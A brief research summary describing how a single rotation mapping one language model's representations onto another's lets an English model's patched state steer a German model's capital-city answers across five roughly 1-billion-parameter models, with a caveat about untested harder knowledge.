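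Researchers computed a single rotation that maps one model's representations onto another's. When they inserted the rotated state of an English model into a German model that was completing a sentence about a country's capital, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer. The effect held for five monolingual models of about 1 billion parameters from different research groups. Recalling capitals is a simple task, and it is not yet known whether the method can transfer the kind of knowledge that makes large multilingual models useful.
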